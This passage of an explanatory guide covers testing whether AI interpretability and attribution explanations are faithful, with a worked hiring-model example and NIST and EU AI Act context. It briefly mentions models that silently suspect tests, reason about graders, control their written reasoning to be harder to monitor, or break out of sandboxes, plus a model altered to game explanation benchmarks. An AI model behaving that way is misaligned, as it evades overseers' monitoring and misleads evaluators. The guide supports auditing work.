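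A predictor model read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had no other information in the transcript-only baseline, but in the other conditions it could use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
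|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or more token positions didn't help Opus, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings.

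The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search the NLA descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other. It found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints mostly repeated what the transcript showed, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by just 0.001.

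Some descriptions helped the predictor and others misled it. In one case, Gemma explained a code expression incorrectly, and the predictor had to judge whether Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. The NLA descriptions contained the mistaken idea but nothing about the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the idea.

In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up one called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%.

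This helps explain why the same tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret often shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt, among many other features that the tools also describe.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. The predictor could read hidden states but not change them (steering), because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against steering. The best achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict.

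All the claims also concern causes that a clean prompt edit can reveal, so an auditor could simply run the edit. The researchers consider the result a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. That is plausible but uncertain, because an unspoken suspicion might resemble a planted secret, in which case the tools could do better.

Another defense of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for an auditor to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published NLA case studies, including the unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing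 easier. Even so, asking a model for guesses takes few resources, so an auditor should do it before training an NLA.

### Deleting what an explanation marks as important

An attribution method scores the words in a prompt by their importance to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of whether such scores are faithful:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

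$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$ for the full input $x$, and $r$ is the set of words marked as important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the marked words, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

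Suppose the hiring model assigns an application a 0.80 probability of rejection, and an attribution marks "one year of experience" as important. Deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only those words gives 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.10. If employment dates elsewhere also show one year of experience, deleting the phrase may barely change the probability. Comprehensiveness would then be low even though lack of experience was the reason for the rejection.

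Both numbers depend on how many tokens count as important, so *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) calculates them for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens.

Longer outputs have no single answer whose probability an auditor can track, so the auditor can instead delete part of the prompt and measure how much the log-probability of the original response falls. The auditor can also generate new responses and measure how often the behavior appears, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that the model may restore the deleted content from memory. For example, if the auditor deletes the sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes from a biography prompt, the model will probably mention the prizes anyway.

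Deleting words can also damage the input so badly that any deleted words would seem important. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares the words an explanation marks as important with 50 random sets of the same size, and tests two ways of removing words. In the paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78, and the explanation marks "gorgeous" and "seductive".

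| Treatment of the other words | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" | Random sets beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | "gorgeous seductive" | 0.72 | 92% |
| Replace them with words from other texts | "gorgeous a seductive an" | 0.61 | 68% |

Both rows give the same explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker in the second. The largest difference between deletion and replacement in the experiments was for a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The marked words beat 86% of random sets of words with deletion but only 43% with replacement, which is worse than chance. With deletion, the explanations did worse than chance in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method.

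A high raw score can hide this problem. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to steps of written reasoning, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the marked steps beat random ones only 19% of the time, so deleting almost any steps would have produced a high score.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

In images, deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another, called the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used 11 baselines, including black, gray, blur-like averages and random noise, to rank more than 15 attribution methods on the same image classifier. The ranking changed substantially with the baseline.

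Two tests can disagree about which input value matters more, even in a linear model. Suppose a model's score is $2x_1 + x_2$, and an input has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ seems more important. But adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the score by 2, and adding 1 to $x_2$ raises it by only 1, so $x_1$ seems more important. Both results are correct because they describe different changes. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, replacing values with zero favors one group of attribution methods and adding random noise favors another.

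A good baseline should remove information without producing an image unlike anything in the training data. None of the existing baselines did both well. Filling the removed region with realistic content can also make a correct explanation seem wrong. For example, if a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an explanation may correctly mark the snow. But an image generator that fills in the marked region will probably draw more snow, so the classification won't change.

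Picard and colleagues propose calculating a baseline from the classifier itself by searching for an image that leaves its last internal layer at zero. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter and accepts a removal test only if the model's training included inputs with that kind of removal. An auditor usually can't retrain the model, so the practical alternative is to use at least two ways of removing words, compare each with random words, and report all the results.

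These measures can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure to a model that detects when words have been removed from an input and adjusts the output accordingly. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model remained as accurate on ordinary inputs. This is mainly a concern when a vendor knows which test an auditor will use.

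A measure can also be wrong without any manipulation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models, one of which was known to reason more faithfully. One measure tracked how much a model's answer changed without its written reasoning, and it scored the more faithful model lower. The difference was statistically significant, so a significance test alone would not have revealed the error.

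### Testing the graders

Language models score many explanations, and flaws in the test data can make those scores meaningless. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied a common test for the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A language model reads a label and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The label gets a high score if the model can tell where the feature is active.

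Chen examined 500 features of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature labels and test results. The site had trimmed most of the positive examples so that the feature activated most strongly on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5.

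The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. A rule that only counted the marks and ignored their positions still scored 0.969. Neither rule uses the label, so a high score on this data doesn't show that a label is good.

This doesn't mean that the language models used the shortcut. They rarely followed it when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model. Chen also compared one scorer's results on the original data with its results on new text without the position cue. The scores were lower on the new text, but the feature rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73). The original scores may therefore still be useful for comparing features, even if their absolute values are misleading.

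One good control is to give the scorer explanations that belong to other features. On the new text, the scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' actual activity when it was given the right explanations and 0.013 when they were shuffled, so it was evidently using the explanations. Chen also recommends reporting the best score that a rule can achieve without reading the explanation. Another check is whether the explainer saw any of the test examples. In one popular software package, the explainer had seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

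The same control works for other graders. Szablewski and colleagues took the judge for one quirk and had it score results from models with a different quirk, which shows how often the judge finds a match by chance. For the hiring model, an auditor could pair each explanation with another applicant's decision. If the grader still accepts most of these mismatched pairs, the explanations are too vague or the grader is too lenient.

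### Tests with human readers

Tests with people can measure several things, and only some of them concern the model.

| What people do | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Mark the words that justify an answer, for comparison with an attribution | Whether the explanation matches human reasons |
| Rate how convincing an explanation is | Plausibility |
| Predict the model's answers with and without the explanation | Whether the explanation helps these readers predict the model |
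| Search for a planted behavior | Whether the tool helps these auditors find it |

DeYoung and colleagues collected human-marked words for seven datasets and found substantial agreement among annotators, but a match with these words shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Basu and Chakraborty compared plausibility and faithfulness in three models, using about 400 examples for each. An explanation's overlap with human-marked words had almost no correlation (between −0.04 and 0.04) with how often it outperformed random words. They tested only one dataset, and samples of this size could have missed a weak relationship.

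Prediction tests are more informative, as long as a comparison group predicts without the explanations. A third group could receive explanations from other applications, to check that any benefit comes from the content. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is accurate either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, heat maps helped users even though they had nothing to do with how the model worked.

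The readers should resemble the people who will use the explanations, because a research team may be able to interpret a list of sparse autoencoder features that a recruiter can't.

### When methods agree

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose two methods each wrongly attribute a model's decision to an applicant's gender in 20% of cases. Both will be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but in up to 20% if they share a flaw. If their errors overlap completely, their agreement adds no evidence.

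Some methods agree because they perform the same calculation. Szablewski and colleagues got similar results from the logit lens and a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, partly because the two are identical at the last layer. A method can also share a calculation with the test used to evaluate it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that an attribution method that scores each feature by setting it to zero should in theory do best on a deletion test that measures changes in probability, because both measure the same effect.

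Other methods share their inputs, as when an activation oracle and an NLA both read the hidden state at Anna's name. Both are also adapted language models that have learned common stereotypes, so if both mention gender, they may be inferring it from the name. A name swap that changes the rejection rate is better corroboration because it measures the model's decisions and doesn't depend on how another model interprets a vector.

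## Recording an explanation result

A developer may publish an explanation in a model card, which is a short description of a model, or in a system card, a longer report on how the model performed in tests. An auditor also keeps a file with enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Before adding a result to any of these documents, the auditor should define the claim, the test that could refute it and what would count as a pass. If the auditor chooses the pass condition after seeing the data, almost any result can pass.

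Someone else should also repeat the test. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a language model does this, given the hypothesis but not the logs or reasoning that led to it. It has to write tests that could disprove the hypothesis as well as tests that could support it, using realistic prompts instead of ordering the tested model to show the behavior. A human colleague could follow the same rules.

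### Tests for the Playbook's four properties

Under Measure 2.9 of its Playbook, NIST suggests testing explanations for "fidelity, consistency, robustness, and interpretability". The entry doesn't define these properties or set a passing score. The table below lists proposed tests for a method that names the main reason the hiring model rejects each application. The numbers are examples, and an auditor should choose their own to suit the stakes.

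| Property | Test | Pass condition, set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | In 40 new applications, change the factor that the explanation names. Separately, change another factor chosen at random. Take 30 samples of each version | Changing the named factor lowers the average rejection rate by at least 20 percentage points more, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Consistency | Two analysts explain the same 40 rejections independently, with new samples | They name the same factor in at least 36 cases |
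| Robustness | Reword the applications without changing the facts, then explain them again | Where the rejection rate moves by less than 10 points, the named factor stays the same in at least 90% of cases |
| Interpretability | Three groups of recruiters predict the model's recommendations. One sees the explanations, one sees none, and one sees explanations from other applications | The first group is at least 10 points more accurate than each of the others, and both 95% intervals exclude zero |

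A method that always gives lack of experience as the explanation would pass the consistency test regardless of what the model was doing, so consistency is of little use without fidelity. The robustness test excludes applications whose rejection rate changed a lot, because a faithful explanation should change when the model's behavior changes.

A second list in the same entry includes resilience to manipulation, which is a reason to use realistic edits that the vendor hasn't seen. NIST also suggests recording the metrics that an organization considered but didn't use, which makes it harder to drop a test quietly after a bad result.

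### Four principles and a complaint from practitioners

NIST researchers had already described what a good explanation needs. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- give explanations that the intended audience understands
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output
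- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output

"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" calls its third principle explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from decision accuracy. A hiring model could correctly reject an unqualified applicant and still give a false account of why. The paper also points out that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some readers. An auditor can therefore keep a technical record and write a short version for applicants, as long as the record supports everything in the short version.

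When NIST asked for comments on its draft XAI whitepaper, Burt and Hall (2020) complained in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* that the draft gave no concrete way to measure explanation accuracy. Companies had told them they feared spending years and millions of dollars on a method that would turn out to be inaccurate or unacceptable to regulators. They suggested testing methods on simulated data with known causes, comparing the explanations with those from simpler models, and checking whether small changes to the data or model change the explanation. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), in *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, also found the draft's treatment of explanation quality incomplete.

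The complaint still largely stands. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues survey published tests of explanation accuracy, such as deleting the pixels that an explanation marks as important. But they describe the metrics as still under development and don't recommend one. The Playbook and the generative AI profile don't recommend one either.

### Recording measurement error

NIST addresses part of the problem in action MS-2.13-001 of the profile. It suggests that organizations create "measurement error models" to show that each metric used before deployment measures the intended concept (construct validity), and that they estimate and document the metric's bias and variance. For a behavior rate, the equation that relates the true rate to the scorer's error rates is such a model.

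A record can also state how wrong the scorer would have to be to overturn the result. In the function-range case, the scorer would need to have missed the mistake in about 25 of the 30 responses to the renamed script, which seems very unlikely.

The treatment of unclear cases can matter as much as the scorer's mistakes. In a pilot evaluation of AI applications by NIST (2025), annotators judged whether applications had broken rules about what information to share. Before calibration, there were 964 annotations:

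- 185 said yes
- 445 said no
- 111 said they were unable to determine
- 223 had no answer because of the annotator's reply to an earlier question

The violation rate is 29% counting only yes and no answers, 25% including undetermined cases, and 19% counting all 964 cases. In the calibrated annotations, 49 of 267 (18%) were yes, although the two sets may not cover the same conversations. NIST lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty as future work on the pilot's scoring method.

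A record should also distinguish the inputs in the test from the wider group they represent. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The same distinction applies to an explanation tested on 40 applications.

### A template with two completed records

The first column below is the template. The second is the record for the renamed parameters. The third is the record for the finding by Herasimchyk and colleagues that BERT's embeddings predicted meaningless numbers almost as well as they predicted people's ratings of words.

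| Entry | Function range | Ratings of words |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in one sentence | In this script, the parameter names `max` and `min` make Gemma more likely to misstate the range of `randomNum` | BERT's token embeddings contain knowledge of qualities such as taste and brightness |
| Status | Tested by intervention on the prompt; supported | Correlational only; not supported by this measure |
| Model version and settings | Gemma-3-27B-IT, no separate reasoning step, temperature 1.0, default limits on which tokens can be sampled, at most 500 output tokens | BERT (add the exact version); no sampling |
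| Prompts and edits | The full prompt with the 50-line script; rename the parameters to `a` and `b`, with the same calculation and function calls | No edits; predict 62 ratings for each word from its embedding |
| Samples and scoring | 30 responses per prompt; Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers one fixed yes-or-no question about each | About 530 words; rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings |
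| Effect with interval | From 26 of 30 to 1 of 30, a drop of 83 points (95% interval: 62 to 92) | 0.74 (add an interval) |
| Control comparisons | With `upper` and `lower`, 57% of responses still contain the mistake, so new names alone don't remove it | Differences in word length score 0.71; random numbers score 0.01 |
| Failed attempts | An explanatory comment had no clear effect (73%), nor did removing the rest of the script (93%) | The original interpretation of the 0.74 failed the word-length control |
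| Scope | One script and one model; no claim about internal computation | One dataset and one measure; no claim about what BERT uses |
| What would overturn it | New samples of both prompts that differ by less than 30 points, or human labels showing that the scorer missed most of the mistakes after the renaming | A measure on which the ratings clearly beat both the word-length control and a prediction of each quality's average |

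The first record still needs new samples of the original prompt, because the 26 in 30 figure comes from the batch in which the pipeline found the mistake. The file should also contain every prompt and response and the exact scoring question. Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe each edit without being given its result, so that the description couldn't hint at the outcome. They also used judge models to check that the description matched what had changed and that the scoring question fairly captured the behavior.

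The second record is worth keeping even though the finding failed, because without it another analyst could get the same correlation of 0.74 and report it as an established result.

### Status labels

A reader of a model card may not know how a probe differs from an intervention, so each result needs a plain label:

- **Tested by intervention:** Someone changed the prompt or a hidden state, measured the behavior and compared the effect with a control. The label should say which of the two they changed.
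- **Correlational only:** Someone measured a relationship without changing anything. Probes, association scores and clusters belong here.
- **Unverified reading:** A tool or the model itself produced an explanation in words that nobody has tested. Examples are feature labels, natural language autoencoder descriptions and the model's stated reasons.

The label describes the kind of evidence, so the record also needs to state whether the claim was supported, not supported or inconclusive. A claim is still labelled "tested by intervention" if the intervention had no effect. An unverified reading can get a stronger label after a test, but only for the part of the claim that the test covered.

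### When to repeat the tests

In the profile, NIST suggests reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning and after adding retrieval, which inserts documents from a database into the prompt. The same changes can invalidate an explanation, as can a new model version, system prompt or sampling setting. Changing the scoring model also requires a retest. A company that uses a hosted model may not hear about every update, so it should also retest on a schedule, such as once a month.

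A basic retest of the function-range result takes 60 responses, 30 to each prompt. If a new version of Gemma gives the correct range before any edit, there is no longer a mistake to explain. If the mistake remains but renaming no longer helps, the old explanation doesn't hold for the new version, and the auditor needs a new one. Findings about hidden states take more work to retest, because an update can change the vectors and make an old probe's readings meaningless. The auditor should add an end date to the old record and keep it, since it still describes the version used for earlier decisions.

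### How system cards report such findings

Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include results from interpretability tools applied to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so or was reasoning about its grader. Most of the examples come with cautions about how far to trust the tools.

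According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's methods for studying Claude Mythos Preview included sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". On its own, such a label is an unverified interpretation. If researchers steered with the feature and the model's behavior changed more than in a control, the effect on behavior would count as tested by intervention. The word "guilt" would still need separate evidence, because a feature that responds to stories about wrongdoing could have the same effect.

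Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts its analyses of model internals in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they seem to be partly a check on the behavioral tests. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research alongside training monitoring, transcript reviews and external testing.

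Some of the most useful hedges in the Mythos 5.1 card concern behavioral results. Anthropic calls a result on influence campaigns "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. It treats the model's skill at controlling its written reasoning as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. An interpretability finding could be hedged the same way, for example as "weak evidence, because nobody has steered the model with this feature". Readers would then know which test is missing, which they couldn't learn from a general warning that the tools are imperfect.

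Corrections to two of Anthropic's system cards show why a record needs exact versions. Anthropic removed a quote from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publishing it, because the quote had come from Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Mythos 5, which had described a grading change not yet part of the published runs. Software that saves the model's name and the scoring rule with every output would help prevent both errors.

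### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people the right to an explanation of a decision made by a deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Some exceptions apply, for example where other EU law already provides the right.

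Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but the postponement could still affect it because it covers only high-risk systems, and Chapter III contains the rules for classifying them. A deployer should therefore check the current text of the Act before relying on the August 2026 date.

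The article doesn't require a particular explanation method or access to hidden states. If the company rejects Anna, it first has to explain what the system did, for example that the model recommended rejection and a recruiter made the final decision. NIST suggests keeping statistics on how often recruiters override the model, and these would help show whether their review makes a difference. The recruiter's account may be unreliable too. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made.

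Edits to Anna's own application would probably be the most useful evidence. The company could tell her that the model recommended rejection in 70 of 100 samples when her application listed one year of experience, and in 20 of 100 when it listed three. This explains the recommendation in terms she can understand, though the recruiter may have had other reasons. Results from other people's applications can help describe the system in general, but they can't show what mattered in her case.

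An association score, a probe, a description of a hidden state or the model's stated reasons would not be enough on their own. If any of them suggests that Anna's gender mattered, the company should run a name swap before deciding what to tell her.

The company should run these edits soon after the decision, on the version of the model that made the recommendation. If the provider retires that version before Anna asks, the company can test only a replacement, which may treat her application differently.
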